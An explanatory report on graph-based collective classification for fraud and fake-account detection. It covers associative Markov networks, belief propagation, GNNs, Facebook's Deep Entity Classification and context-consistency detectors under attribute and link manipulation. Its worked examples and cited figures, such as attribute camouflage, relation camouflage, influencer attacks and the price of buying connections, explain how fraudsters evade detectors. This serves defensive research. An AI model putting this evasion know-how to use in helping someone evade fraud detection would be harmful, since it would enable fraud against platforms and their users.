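# Collective classification under adversarial manipulation of attributes and links

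## What is collective classification, and what can an adversary change?

Collective classification is the task of labelling a set of connected objects together, using both the properties of each object and its connections to the others. The objects might be web pages that link to each other, scientific papers that cite each other, or bank accounts that exchange payments. The labels might be topics, though in security work there are usually just two, malicious and benign. Machine-learning researchers developed many of the methods on problems where nobody had a reason to interfere with the result, such as sorting web pages by subject. Companies have since used them to detect spammers, fraudsters and makers of malware, who want to avoid detection and can often change the data the classifier relies on.

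The data form a graph in which each object is a node. An attribute is a property of a single node, such as a word on a page or the age of an account. A link is a recorded relationship between two nodes, such as a friendship or a payment. An attribute-only detector judges each node by its own attributes, while a relational detector also uses the links.

### One node at a time, or all together

A spam filter is a familiar attribute-only detector. In Lowd's example from *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, the filter scores each message using only that message's words. The word "cheap" has a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" has a weight of 1.5, so a message with both words scores 2.5, passes the threshold of 1.0 and is classified as spam.

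Joint labelling works differently, as a small invented network shows. Three accounts, A1, A2 and A3, are all linked to each other. Their attributes give them scores of +2, +2 and −1 for the label "bad", and 0 each for the label "good". Each link between two accounts with the same label adds 1 to the total. Ties count as bad.

An attribute-only detector compares the two scores of each account. A1 and A2 have 2 for bad against 0 for good, so both are bad. A3 has −1 against 0, so A3 passes as good. A joint method instead scores whole labellings of the network, of which there are eight:

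| A1 | A2 | A3 | Attribute scores | Agreeing links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | bad | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 3 | **6** |
| bad | bad | good | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 1 | 5 |
| bad | good | good | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| good | bad | good | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| good | good | good | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| bad | good | bad | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| good | bad | bad | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
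| good | good | bad | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | 0 |

"All bad" scores highest with 6, and "only A3 good" comes second with 5. Calling A3 bad loses one point on its attributes but gains two on its links to A1 and A2, so the joint method catches an account that the attribute-only detector misses. However, the margin is only one point, and all the evidence against A3 comes from its links. An honest user who happened to be friends with two fraudsters would also be labeled bad.

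Listing every labelling is feasible for three accounts, but n accounts have 2ⁿ labellings, so practical methods need a shortcut. *Recurrent Collective Classification* (Fan and Huang, 2017) sets out one such method, the iterative classification algorithm, step by step. The algorithm starts from a provisional label for every node. For each node, it then computes a summary of the neighbours' current labels (often their average), feeds that summary and the node's own attributes to an ordinary classifier, and repeats until the labels stop changing. If the three accounts start from their attribute-only labels, A3 has two bad neighbours in the first round. Bad now scores −1 + 2 = 1 for A3 and good scores 0, so A3 switches to bad, and no labels change after that. Fan and Huang also point out a weakness in the usual training procedure, which computes the summaries from the neighbours' true labels.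 At prediction time only guessed labels are available, and a classifier that relies too heavily on them can spread an early mistake through the network.

### Homophily

The extra point for agreeing links makes sense only if linked nodes tend to share a label, a tendency called homophily. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) measures it by the homophily ratio, the fraction of links that join two nodes with the same true label. If A1, A2 and A3 are all in fact malicious, the ratio in their network is 3/3 = 1.

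The usual argument for homophily among fake accounts on social networks is that real users reject most of their friend requests, so the fakes connect mostly to each other and have few links to real users. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan also report evidence against this. A large study of the Chinese network Renren by Yang and colleagues found that fake accounts often sat inside communities of real users. Homophily therefore needs to be checked in each dataset, and an adversary may be able to reduce it on purpose.

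Some networks show the opposite pattern, heterophily, in which links mostly join nodes with different labels. In one of Lowd's examples, fraudsters on an online auction site deal with a separate class of accomplices, and the links between the two groups reveal the fraud. A method that rewards only agreement between linked nodes would misclassify nodes in such a graph.

### Three ways of using the links

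The scoring rule in the table is a small case of an associative Markov network (AMN), a joint model of labels that Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller, in *Learning Associative Markov Networks*, presented as a way to capture "guilt by association". Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, writes the score of a labelling y as

h(w, x, y) = Σ wⱼᵏ xᵢⱼ yᵢᵏ + Σ wₑᵏ yᵢᵏ yⱼᵏ

The first sum runs over all nodes i, attributes j and labels k. xᵢⱼ is 1 if node i has attribute j, yᵢᵏ is 1 if the labelling gives node i the label k, and the weight wⱼᵏ measures how strongly attribute j favours label k. The second sum runs over all linked pairs of nodes i and j and all labels k. Its product yᵢᵏ yⱼᵏ is 1 only when both nodes have label k, which adds the non-negative reward wₑᵏ to the score. In the three-account network, the +2, +2 and −1 come from the first sum, and wₑᵏ is 1 for both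 labels. Training picks the weights so that the true labelling scores higher than every other labelling by at least a margin that grows with the number of nodes the other labelling gets wrong.

With two labels, an algorithm can find the best labelling of an AMN exactly and in reasonable time by solving a minimum-cut problem. The problem can be pictured as two pegs, one for "bad" and one for "good", with a string tying each account to the peg its attributes favour. The string's strength equals the strength of that preference, and each link between accounts is another string, of strength 1. The best labelling comes from separating the pegs by cutting strings with the smallest total strength. A1 and A2 are each tied to the bad peg by a string of strength 2, and A3 is tied to the good peg by a string of strength 1. Keeping A3 "good" would mean cutting its two links, which have a total strength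 of 2. Cutting its string to the good peg removes a strength of only 1, so A3 is labelled "bad", which agrees with the table.

Another family of methods spreads scores outward from nodes whose labels are already known. Its best-known member, belief propagation, repeatedly passes probabilities along the links. On graphs with loops it may never settle, and it has to store separate messages for every link. Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues (2014), in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation*, replaced the procedure with a system of linear equations that has a closed-form solution and convergence guarantees, and that can handle heterophily as well as homophily. Security researchers use a version called linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), which Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, write as

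p = q + (A⊙W)p

The vector q holds each node's prior score, which is θ if the node is already labelled malicious, −θ if it is labelled benign and 0 otherwise, where 0 < θ ≤ 1. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Every entry of W is the same link weight w, between 0 and 0.5, and a larger w represents a stronger belief in homophily. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so A⊙W has w for each link and 0 elsewhere. The vector p holds the final scores. Under the equation, each node's final score equals its prior score plus w times the sum of its neighbours' final scores. The computer starts from some p, evaluates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new p and repeats until the scores settle. A node with a negative final score is classified as benign.

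Suppose investigators have confirmed that A1 and A2 are malicious and know nothing about A3. With θ = 1 and w = 0.25, the priors are 1, 1 and 0. The scores converge to 1.6 for A1 and A2, since 1 + 0.25 × (1.6 + 0.8) = 1.6, and to 0.8 for A3, since 0 + 0.25 × (1.6 + 1.6) = 0.8. LinLBP flags A3 without using any of A3's attributes. Other methods in this family compute the priors from attributes. SybilFrame, one of the detectors in Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan's survey, bases its priors partly on how often other users accept an account's requests.

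A graph neural network (GNN) passes along something richer than a label or a score. It keeps a list of numbers for every node, called a representation, which at the start is simply the node's attributes. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, give a general formula for one round, which for a single kind of link comes to

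new hᵥ = σ(hᵥ ⊕ AGG{hᵤ : u has a link to v})

AGG condenses the neighbours' representations into one, for example by averaging them. The operator ⊕ combines the result with the node's own representation, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After the last round, the network turns each representation into a label. Training adjusts the weights in these steps until the network labels the training nodes correctly.

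The graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that researchers attack most often, uses a weighted average in which each node also counts as its own neighbour. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) give the formula in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Each of the three accounts has two neighbours plus itself, so every weight is 1/3. If the only attribute is the "bad" score and the trained weights leave it unchanged, one round gives all three accounts a score of (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, which makes A3 indistinguishable from A1 and A2. The same averaging would make a fraudster with enough harmless neighbours look harmless. A second round brings in the neighbours of neighbours.

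### Where relational detectors are at work

Wang and Gong note that graph-based classification is used to detect malware, fake users on social networks, fake reviews and auction fraud, and that industry had already deployed collective classifiers against malware and fraudulent accounts. Torkamani adds web spam and counter-terrorism. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, also covers stolen payment cards and money laundering.

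The largest current systems are in payments. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a GNN for detecting credit fraud on the Chinese payment service Weixin Pay. Its graph has billions of nodes and links and changes daily. The links join users to recorded risk events, such as a suspicious cash-out, so two users can be connected through an event even if they have never dealt with each other. *Grad* (2025) presents another fraud detector tested on the same company's platform. In its pipeline, blacklists and fixed rules screen every user first, and the graph model examines those who get past them.

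Human experts often remain part of the process. The system in *GraphFAS* (2026) has handled millions of accounts and other nodes a day for more than two years. Experts choose the starting nodes, software searches the surrounding transaction graph for telling patterns, and the experts check that the patterns are stable before they go live. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) uses a related approach that needs no labels. It groups 25 million accounts by their links and looks for fraud rings among the groups.

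### What the adversary can change

A threat model specifies what an adversary knows, what it can change and how much it can change. In collective classification, an adversary can alter attributes, alter links or add new nodes.

Adversaries mostly control their own attributes. A spammer writes the spam page and a fake user fills in the fake profile, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note that generative AI now produces convincing photographs, biographies and posts for such profiles. Links often need someone else's consent. A fake account can send a friend request, but the recipient decides whether to accept it. This is the main reason to expect links to expose an adversary whose profile looks genuine. But some links need no consent. Torkamani recalls that when search engines began to rank pages by their incoming links, spammers posted comments on unrelated blogs with links back to their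 own sites.

In node injection, the adversary adds new nodes, chooses their attributes and links, and leaves the existing nodes alone. Someone who runs fake accounts would do this by registering more of them.

In fraud research, Dou and colleagues call two of these tactics feature camouflage (attribute camouflage in this report) and relation camouflage. In attribute camouflage, a malicious node takes on attributes like those of benign nodes, or at least sheds the ones that give it away. For example, a fraudster may insert special characters into a fake review to get it past a text filter. In relation camouflage, a malicious node acquires links to benign nodes so that its neighbourhood looks normal, for instance when a fraudster posts ordinary reviews or connects to reputable users. A graph may record several kinds of link, and the camouflage need not cover them all. *SCFCRC* (2025), which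 presents a detector for both tactics, illustrates this with fraudsters who mix with normal users under one kind of link and keep mostly to each other under another.

The target node is the one the adversary wants classified as benign, and it need not be the node that the adversary changes. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the "attacker" nodes, which the adversary controls. They call the attack direct if the adversary controls the target itself, and an influencer attack if the adversary controls only other nodes. Editing A1's profile to try to get A3 classified as benign would be an influencer attack. This kind of attack cannot work against an attribute-only detector that has already been trained, because A1's profile then has no effect on A3's label.

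### Knowledge and budget

Wang and Gong describe the adversary's knowledge by whether it knows the detector's parameters (θ and w for LinLBP), which nodes carry training labels, and all or only part of the graph. An insider might know everything, while an outsider knows its own accounts and the links among them, and can collect part of the rest of the graph with a web crawler. For cryptocurrency, an outsider can see the transaction graph because the ledger is public. Even so, many experiments assume full knowledge. Zügner and colleagues do so by default to measure the worst case, which is reasonable as long as the result isn't taken as a forecast of what ordinary fraudsters achieve.

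The budget limits the number or the total cost of the changes. Torkamani allows up to D changes to yes-or-no attributes anywhere in the network. Zügner and colleagues count attributes and links together:

Σ|X − X′| + Σ|A − A′| ≤ Δ

X and A are the original attribute and adjacency matrices, X′ and A′ are the altered ones, and Δ is the budget. The second sum counts each link once. This rule counts an added word and an added friendship equally, which is convenient but not very realistic. Zügner and colleagues also require the changes to be hard to notice. For example, the distribution of the number of links per node should stay about the same.

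Wang and Gong instead score each link by how hard it is for the adversary to change. A link between two of the adversary's own accounts scores low, and one to a normal user's account scores higher because the adversary has to compromise that account first. They also cap the number of links that can change at any one node at K. Their adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total score that makes the detector label all its malicious target nodes as benign, which is a false negative rate of 1. Others fix a limit on the total change and ask how much damage the adversary can do within it.

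A cap on changes per node matters because a percentage of all links doesn't show how much an adversary can change around any one node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that even a budget of 5% of the links allows 798 changes on Cora-ML, a citation network that researchers often use for tests, where the average node has 5.68 links. Without a cap per node, an adversary could replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes within that budget.

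### Evasion, poisoning and the shared graph

Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack changes the data on which a trained classifier makes predictions, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the data from which the classifier learns. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) writes both as a search for the altered graph G′ that maximises the classifier's errors. The parameters come from training on the clean graph in evasion and on G′ in poisoning. Poisoning is the harder problem to solve because the adversary has to work out how each change would alter the training.

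The distinction is clear for separate emails or images, because the training examples and the later ones are different objects, but in a graph they may be the same. Much of the research uses the transductive setting, in which one graph contains both the labelled and the unlabelled nodes, and the classifier trains on all of it, including the attributes and links of the unlabelled nodes. If a fraudster adds a link to an unlabelled account before training, the link affects what the classifier learns and is still there when it classifies that account. Zügner and colleagues conclude that an attack on the test data in this setting is also a poisoning attack. The distinction is even less clear for LinLBP, which has no separate training stage and puts the known labels and the current graph into the same equation every time.

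In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive only after training. Erdogan and colleagues ran the same attacks in both settings. With a budget of 5% of the links, poisoning cut a GCN's accuracy on the citation network Cora from 78% to 46% when the test nodes were part of the training graph, but only from 75% to 68% when they arrived later. Evasion was about equally effective in both settings. Much of poisoning's strength in the shared graph presumably comes from its ability to rewire the test nodes themselves.

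Gosch and colleagues found the opposite problem in tests of defences. Suppose the defender trains on a clean graph that already includes the test nodes, and the adversary changes the graph afterwards. The defender could store the clean graph, ignore later changes and predict from the stored copy. No evasion attack could then succeed, and accuracy on the clean graph would not fall. Such a detector would be useless against new accounts, yet it would get a perfect score for robustness. Gosch and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice, since most of the benefit that earlier work had credited to one defence came from information about the clean test nodes leaking into training. *EvA* (2025), a later paper on attacks, also warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) avoids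 the problem by training on a graph without the test nodes and adding the adversary's nodes only at test time.

A deployed fraud detector fits neither setting exactly. New accounts keep arriving, as in the inductive setting, but old ones stay in the graph and their links keep changing. If the company retrains the detector on the current graph, a link that a fraudster added to evade the old model becomes training data for the next one.

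## Why can links expose an adversary whose attributes look innocent?

An adversary controls its own attributes but has much less control over those of its neighbours. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that Facebook runs on all its active accounts, and gives friend requests as an example. The owner of a fake account decides how many requests that account sends, but not how many its friends send. If a detector uses evidence from the friends, the adversary can't directly set the values it wants.

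Links can expose an adversary because it cannot edit the attributes of its honest neighbours, and linking to an honest neighbour usually requires consent, time or money. The argument needs both conditions. If links to honest users were easy to form, an adversary could choose neighbours with whatever attributes it liked, and being unable to edit them would hardly matter.

Suppose a fake account has ten friends, all fakes that the same person registered this week, so the average age of its friends' accounts is about zero. If honest accounts are six years old on average, the adversary needs 20 honest friends to raise that average to four, since (20 × 6 + 10 × 0) / 30 = 4. If honest users accept a quarter of requests from strangers, that takes about 80 requests, and the 60 refusals are also evidence against the account. But a fake account with no fake friends needs only one honest friend to bring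 the average to about six.

### What a link to an honest user costs

Detectors such as *SybilBlind* (2018) rely on honest users to reject most requests from fake accounts. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts on Renren and found that recipients accepted 79% of friend requests from the genuine accounts and 26% from the fakes. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar figure for Facebook, where 32.4% of 8,888 users had accepted a request from a fake account posing as a stranger.

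Most people refuse friend requests from fake accounts, but a script can keep sending them. At a 26% acceptance rate, 400 requests bring in about 100 honest friends. An adversary can also choose its targets. The fake accounts on Renren tended to approach popular users, who are less careful about strangers. Of these fake accounts, 77% posed as women, while women make up 47% of Renren's users. An adversary can also buy connections. Boshmaf and colleagues cite an underground price of $26 or less for connecting fake accounts with 1,000 users.

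As a result, fakes on Renren hardly clustered. Among 667,723 known fakes, only 20% had at least one fake friend. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 internal links and about 9.8 million links to normal users, so only 1.4% of its links joined two fakes. A detector that spreads suspicion from one fake to the next would find very few of them. The sample may understate clustering somewhat, because about 100,000 of these fakes came from a detector that looked for accounts whose friends don't know each other. Renren had caught the rest by other methods.

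The same detector shows that links can expose a fake account even without homophily. A genuine user's friends often know each other, whereas the strangers a script befriends mostly don't. Yang and colleagues measured this with the clustering coefficient, the share of possible links among an account's friends that exist. It averaged 0.0386 for genuine accounts and 0.0006 for fakes. A simple rule combining this coefficient with the rate of friend requests and the share accepted caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine accounts.

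Boshmaf and colleagues instead looked at the honest users who accept such requests, whom they call victims. An adversary controls neither its victims' profiles nor their behaviour, so it can't easily disguise them. Their system, Íntegro, first uses profile data, such as the number of friends, to predict which users are likely to accept a fake's request. It then gives the links of these likely victims less weight and ranks every account by how likely a short random walk from a trusted account is to end there. Fakes connected to the network through victims end up near the bottom.

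The predictions only had to be better than random guessing. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, the model scored a random victim above a random non-victim 76% of the time. Analysts then checked a sample of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that 95% were fake. The figure was 43% for SybilRank, a similar ranking that gives all links the same weight. Both rankings did badly in simulations where the fakes befriended the trusted accounts.

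Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, also use differences in how well users resist fake requests. They assume that a network can check the resistance of a limited number of users, and they give algorithms for choosing which ones. Adding this step before existing detectors notably improved the results.

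### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

Xu and colleagues distinguish direct features from deep features. A direct feature is an attribute of a single object, such as an account's age or a group's size. A deep feature summarises the direct features of linked objects, such as the average age of an account's friends. Facebook's graph contains groups, photos, devices and internet addresses as well as people, so a deep feature can also describe the other accounts registered from the same internet address. Such features expose fakes that a script created in a batch, even if each profile looks convincing.

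For numerical attributes, the software computes statistics such as the mean, the variance and the 25th percentile. For categorical attributes such as country, it computes statistics such as the share of the most common value and the number of distinct values. It goes two steps out into the graph and produces more than 20,000 features for each account. To limit computation, it uses at most 50 neighbours per feature and draws a new random sample each time it reclassifies the account. The procedure resembles a GNN with fixed summaries instead of learned ones.

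The classifier ignores the account's own attributes. In an earlier experiment, a spam detector came to rely mainly on one such attribute, whether the account had posted a web link, and flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also evade the detector by putting the address inside a picture.

To change a deep feature, an adversary has to change an attribute of many objects that belong to other people, or own the neighbouring objects too. Xu and colleagues consider a large group of fake accounts linked to each other. If the group is isolated from the rest of the graph, its isolation is suspicious. If it connects to real accounts, the two-step features again include data from people the adversary doesn't control. The adversary also doesn't know what a real circle of friends looks like across all those features. This argument is plausible, but Xu and colleagues support it with reasoning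 and the system's record in use, and did not test it with a simulated attack.

A model with 20,000 features needs many labelled examples, and careful human labels are expensive, so Facebook trains in two stages. The first stage uses rough labels from user reports, fixed rules and known waves of attacks. It has about 32 million labels of abuse, plus 260 million accounts presumed benign. Reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels and found that 90–95% were right. A neural network learns to predict four kinds of abuse at once (fake, compromised, spam and scam accounts), and its last hidden layer condenses the features into 32 numbers. In the second stage, a small set of decision trees learns from those 32 numbers and 240,000 human labels.

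Xu and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 accounts, half of them abusive, that had already got past Facebook's earlier checks. They set the threshold so that 95% of the flagged accounts were abusive. The two-stage system caught 50% of the abusive accounts, compared with 22% for a single-stage version. A model based only on each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of links, because the behavioural model had only about a hundred features and was trained only on the human labels.

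In a month of live use, at least 97% of the accounts the system flagged were abusive. Abusive accounts made up 3.8% of those on Facebook, 27% less than the 5.2% that Xu and colleagues estimate there would have been without the system. Adversaries had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detectors within hours, but the company had no reports of this after launching the system. That is good field evidence for the argument from control. However, the count of missed accounts comes from human reviewers, so it leaves out any fake that could fool them.

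### Does a node match its neighbours?

Facebook's system learns from labelled examples of abuse, which often arrive late or not at all. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, propose checking whether a node's attributes agree with the average attributes of its neighbours, which requires no examples of fraud. They reason that honest accounts come to match the accounts they deal with, because repeated dealings shape both sides. A new malicious account has no such history, so even if it copies an honest account's attributes, they won't match those of its own neighbours.

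A node's context here means the average of each attribute over its neighbours. For some attributes, high values at a node tend to go with low values among its neighbours, so the method first reverses the sign of the averages for those attributes.

The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that here learns which combinations of attributes and context are common among legitimate nodes. Each of its n hidden units computes a weighted sum aⱼ of the node's attributes and a second sum gⱼ from the context. A gate shrinks gⱼ when the context is unlike those in the training data. The Context Boost score is

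CB = Σ [softplus(aⱼ + gⱼ) − softplus(aⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the hidden units and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large z. The score measures how much better a node fits the model once the model takes its neighbourhood into account.

A single unit with aⱼ = 1 adds 4.02 − 1.31 = 2.71 to the score if the context contributes gⱼ = 3. It adds only 0.15 if the gate has shrunk gⱼ to 0.2, and 0 if there is no context. In the trained Ethereum model, the median legitimate wallet scored 1,046 and an injected adversary scored 28. The detector flags nodes with low scores, using a threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate nodes.

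Bayram and Cordy prove that legitimate nodes score higher than adversaries on average, given five assumptions:

1. Legitimate nodes' attributes agree with their context on average.
2. A fixed share of the hidden units often respond positively to both the attributes and the context of a legitimate node.
3. The average size of attributes and contexts is finite.
4. An adversary's context can produce only a limited positive response in the hidden units.
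5. For legitimate nodes, the units that respond to both add more to the score than all the units together subtract, by a margin of at least γ per unit.

Under the fifth assumption, the average legitimate score is at least nγ. For an adversary, each unit can add at most gⱼ to the score, because softplus never rises faster than its input, and it adds nothing if gⱼ is negative. This limit holds whatever the adversary's attributes are, so camouflaging them cannot lift the score above it. If the adversary's context adds at most γ − ε per unit on average, for some positive ε, the two average scores differ by at least nε.

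The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that adversaries lack a convincing context. Its fourth assumption is the argument from control in mathematical form. The result also concerns averages. Bayram and Cordy derive limits on the error rates from it, but acknowledge that these can be too loose to be informative. On the Ethereum data, the theoretical limit on the variance of the scores is 8,300 times the measured variance.

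### Tests on Ethereum and Reddit

The Ethereum data contain 153,477 wallets, 1,127 of them labeled as phishing. Each wallet has 38 attributes, such as transaction counts and volumes. The Reddit data contain 10,984 users, 366 of them banned. Each user has 73 attributes, which mostly describe the language of their posts, and links join users who are active in the same forums. Bayram and Cordy simulated several attacks and compared their detector with the same model without context. The table shows the percentage of attackers caught at a threshold set for 5% false positives.

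| Simulated attack | Ethereum, with context | Ethereum, without | Reddit, with context | Reddit, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent attributes, random context | 100 | 52 | 97 | 11 |
| Attribute camouflage, random context | 100 | 11 | 98 | 4 |
| Fraudulent attributes, links to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes | 97 | 52 | 88 | 11 |

Under attribute camouflage on Ethereum, context raised detection from 11% to 100%. The low figure was almost inevitable because the simulated attackers took their attributes from the legitimate distribution. An attribute-only detector should therefore catch about 5% of them, the same rate at which it wrongly flags legitimate nodes. The 100% also calls for some caution, because these attackers' contexts were random numbers, while a real fraudster has real neighbours, even if they are a poor match.

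Access to links did not guarantee detection either. A GCN trained with 932 labelled phishing wallets caught only 30% of the camouflaged attackers on Ethereum, while GraphSAGE, another GNN, caught 78%. One possible reason is that a GCN blends a node's attributes with its neighbours', which can hide a mismatch between them, whereas GraphSAGE processes the two separately before combining them.

Bayram and Cordy also tested adversaries who control their neighbours. Attackers with fraudulent attributes linked themselves to decoys with nearly legitimate attributes. With two decoys, the detector caught 92% of the attackers on Ethereum and 61% on Reddit, and with twelve it caught all of them on both. But these attackers did not disguise their own attributes. The score depends only on a node's attributes and its neighbours' average, so an adversary who copied an honest node's attributes and gave its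 decoys the attributes of that node's neighbours would get the same score as the honest node. On Ethereum this would take many real transactions, but nobody would have to consent to a link.

### Where the signal fails

Genuine links weaken detection. In one experiment, Bayram and Cordy started with the phishing wallets' own contexts and gradually mixed in the average legitimate context. Detection fell from 66% to 56% at an even mix, and to 4% when the context was entirely legitimate. Real adversaries build up links over time. When the detector scored the actual phishing wallets with the neighbourhoods they had acquired, it ranked a random phishing wallet as more suspicious than a random legitimate one 84% of the time. For banned Reddit users the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The banned users matched their neighbours about as well as everyone else did. The near-perfect results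 therefore apply to newly injected accounts and are little evidence about established ones.

Training data are another weak point. The method needs no examples of fraud, but it needs a pool of nodes presumed legitimate, which the main experiments defined using the datasets' benign labels. When Bayram and Cordy made 10% of the pool fraudulent, detection of attackers with links to well-connected legitimate wallets fell from 80.5% to 39% on Ethereum, while detection on Reddit hardly changed.

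An attacker who knows the model can do more damage. Bayram and Cordy let such an attacker adjust attributes and context together, in whatever direction raised the score most. With the largest changes allowed, the chance that the model ranked a random attacker as more suspicious than a random legitimate node fell to 66% on Ethereum and 7% on Reddit, so on Reddit the attackers nearly always looked more legitimate than the real users. This test is harsher than real life in one respect, because the attacker can edit the context directly instead of having to acquire suitable neighbours.

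The method also requires honest nodes to match their neighbours better than malicious ones do, but it can work even when overall agreement is weak. Among 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing site, the average cosine similarity between attributes and context was only 0.215 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.30 on Ethereum and 0.68 on Reddit. The detector still caught 79% to 97% of the attackers, depending on the attack.

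It did much worse on reviews from Yelp, where the graph links reviews of the same product from the same month. Fraudulent reviews there matched their neighbours slightly better than honest ones did, with similarities of 0.306 and 0.293. Detection of attribute camouflage dropped to 41.5%, while GraphSAGE, which learned from labelled examples, caught 62.7%. The argument that adversaries have less control over their links than over their attributes is weak for this kind of graph, because reviewers need nobody's consent to link their reviews, and a group can link its own reviews by posting about one product in the same month.

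### Honest accounts with suspicious neighbours

Honest users can't set their neighbours' attributes either. A relational detector may therefore flag an honest user because of their neighbours, and changing their own behaviour may not clear them. Xu and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, the "forced-embedding" attack, in which a group of abusive accounts befriends an honest user so that the user's neighbourhood looks abusive. They expect the attack to be difficult, because Facebook's system ignores requests that the user has not accepted, and a single bad link is not enough to cause a misclassification. Users who accept almost every request would be most at risk.

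New users pose a different problem because they have few links. On Tuenti, 93% of those who had joined within the last 30 days had 46 friends or fewer, compared with an average of 254 for all users. Boshmaf and colleagues left these newcomers out of their test because Íntegro would have ranked many of them among the fakes. Excluding them protects honest newcomers, but it also exempts every new fake from detection for a month. The Context Boost detector has the same difficulty, since a new account may lack a context whether it is honest or not.

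As a graph grows, a detector can also flag honest nodes. Bayram and Cordy added 50% more links to the graph and simulated gradual changes in the attributes. With its threshold unchanged, the detector flagged 37% of legitimate wallets and 35% of legitimate Reddit users. Recalculating the threshold from current data brought both figures back to 5%.

Even a 5% false-positive rate is high when fraud is rare. On the Ethereum data, it would mean flagging about 7,600 legitimate wallets. Even if the detector caught all 1,127 phishing wallets, it would flag nearly seven legitimate wallets for each phishing one. Facebook's system is far more precise, but it has removed hundreds of millions of accounts. At 97% precision, every 100 million removals would include about three million mistakes.

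These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Xu and colleagues excluded each account's own age, gender and country from the model, partly to avoid penalising groups that fake accounts often imitate. But friends tend to be similar in these ways, so features computed from an account's friends could reintroduce some of that information. In their data, they found no statistically significant difference in the system's performance for any group.

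An honest user may be unable to change the evidence, so the remedy has to come after the account is scored. Bayram and Cordy recommend using their score to rank cases for human review, and advise against blocking accounts automatically. Facebook does act on its classifications, but lets the owner of a flagged account complete a verification challenge or ask for a human review.

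## What happens when the adversary changes attributes?

An adversary who edits a node's attributes can change that node's label under any detector that uses them. Lowd illustrates this with the spam filter described earlier, which gives a message containing "cheap" and "mortgage" a score of 2.5, above the threshold of 1.0. The spammer adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", which each have a weight of −1.0, so the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through. The defender then retrains the filter, and the four weights become 1.5, 2.0, −0.5 and −0.5. The same message scores 2.5 again and is classified as spam until the spammer finds other words to add.

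In that contest, the classifier labels each message independently. With a relational detector, an edit to one account can also change the labels of others, which can help or hurt the adversary.

### How a changed attribute spreads

The three linked accounts show both effects. A1, A2 and A3 have "bad" scores of +2, +2 and −1, and each has a "good" score of 0. Each link between accounts with the same label adds 1, and ties count as bad. Suppose all three accounts are malicious, and each change to a profile lowers that account's "bad" score by 1.

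If the adversary only wants to hide A3, it doesn't have to change anything to get past the attribute-only detector, which already passes A3. The joint method labels all three accounts bad, with a total of 6, against 5 for the labelling in which only A3 is good. One change to A3 lowers the all-bad total to 5, and a tie still counts as bad. A second change lowers it to 4, and A3 passes. The links therefore raise the number of changes needed to hide A3 from zero to two.

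Hiding all three accounts, however, takes fewer changes against the joint method. The attribute-only detector requires six, because A1 and A2 must each go from 2 to −1. The joint method requires four, one on A1 and three on A2, which leaves scores of 1, −1 and −1. "All good" then wins with a total of 3, while "all bad" totals 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 2 and "only A1 bad" totals 1 + 1 = 2. A1's attributes still point to "bad", so the attribute-only detector would still catch it. But in the joint method, calling A1 good loses one point on its attributes and gains two on its links, so the links that exposed A3 now help hide A1.

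The table shows how many of the three accounts the adversary can hide if it spends its budget as well as possible.

| Changes allowed | Hidden from the attribute-only detector | Hidden from the joint method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

With up to three changes, the joint method does at least as well as the attribute-only detector, but with four it passes the whole group. The attribute-only detector passes the whole group only when every score is below zero, whereas the joint method ranks "all good" above "all bad" as soon as the three scores add up to less than zero. In the joint method, A3's innocent profile therefore offsets part of A1's suspicious one.

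The adversary can also hide A3 without changing A3's profile, by making four changes only to A1 that bring A1's score to −2. The labeling "all bad" then totals 2, while "all good" and "only A2 bad" total 3 each, and A3 is labeled good in both. This is called an influencer attack, and it takes twice as many changes as editing A3 directly.

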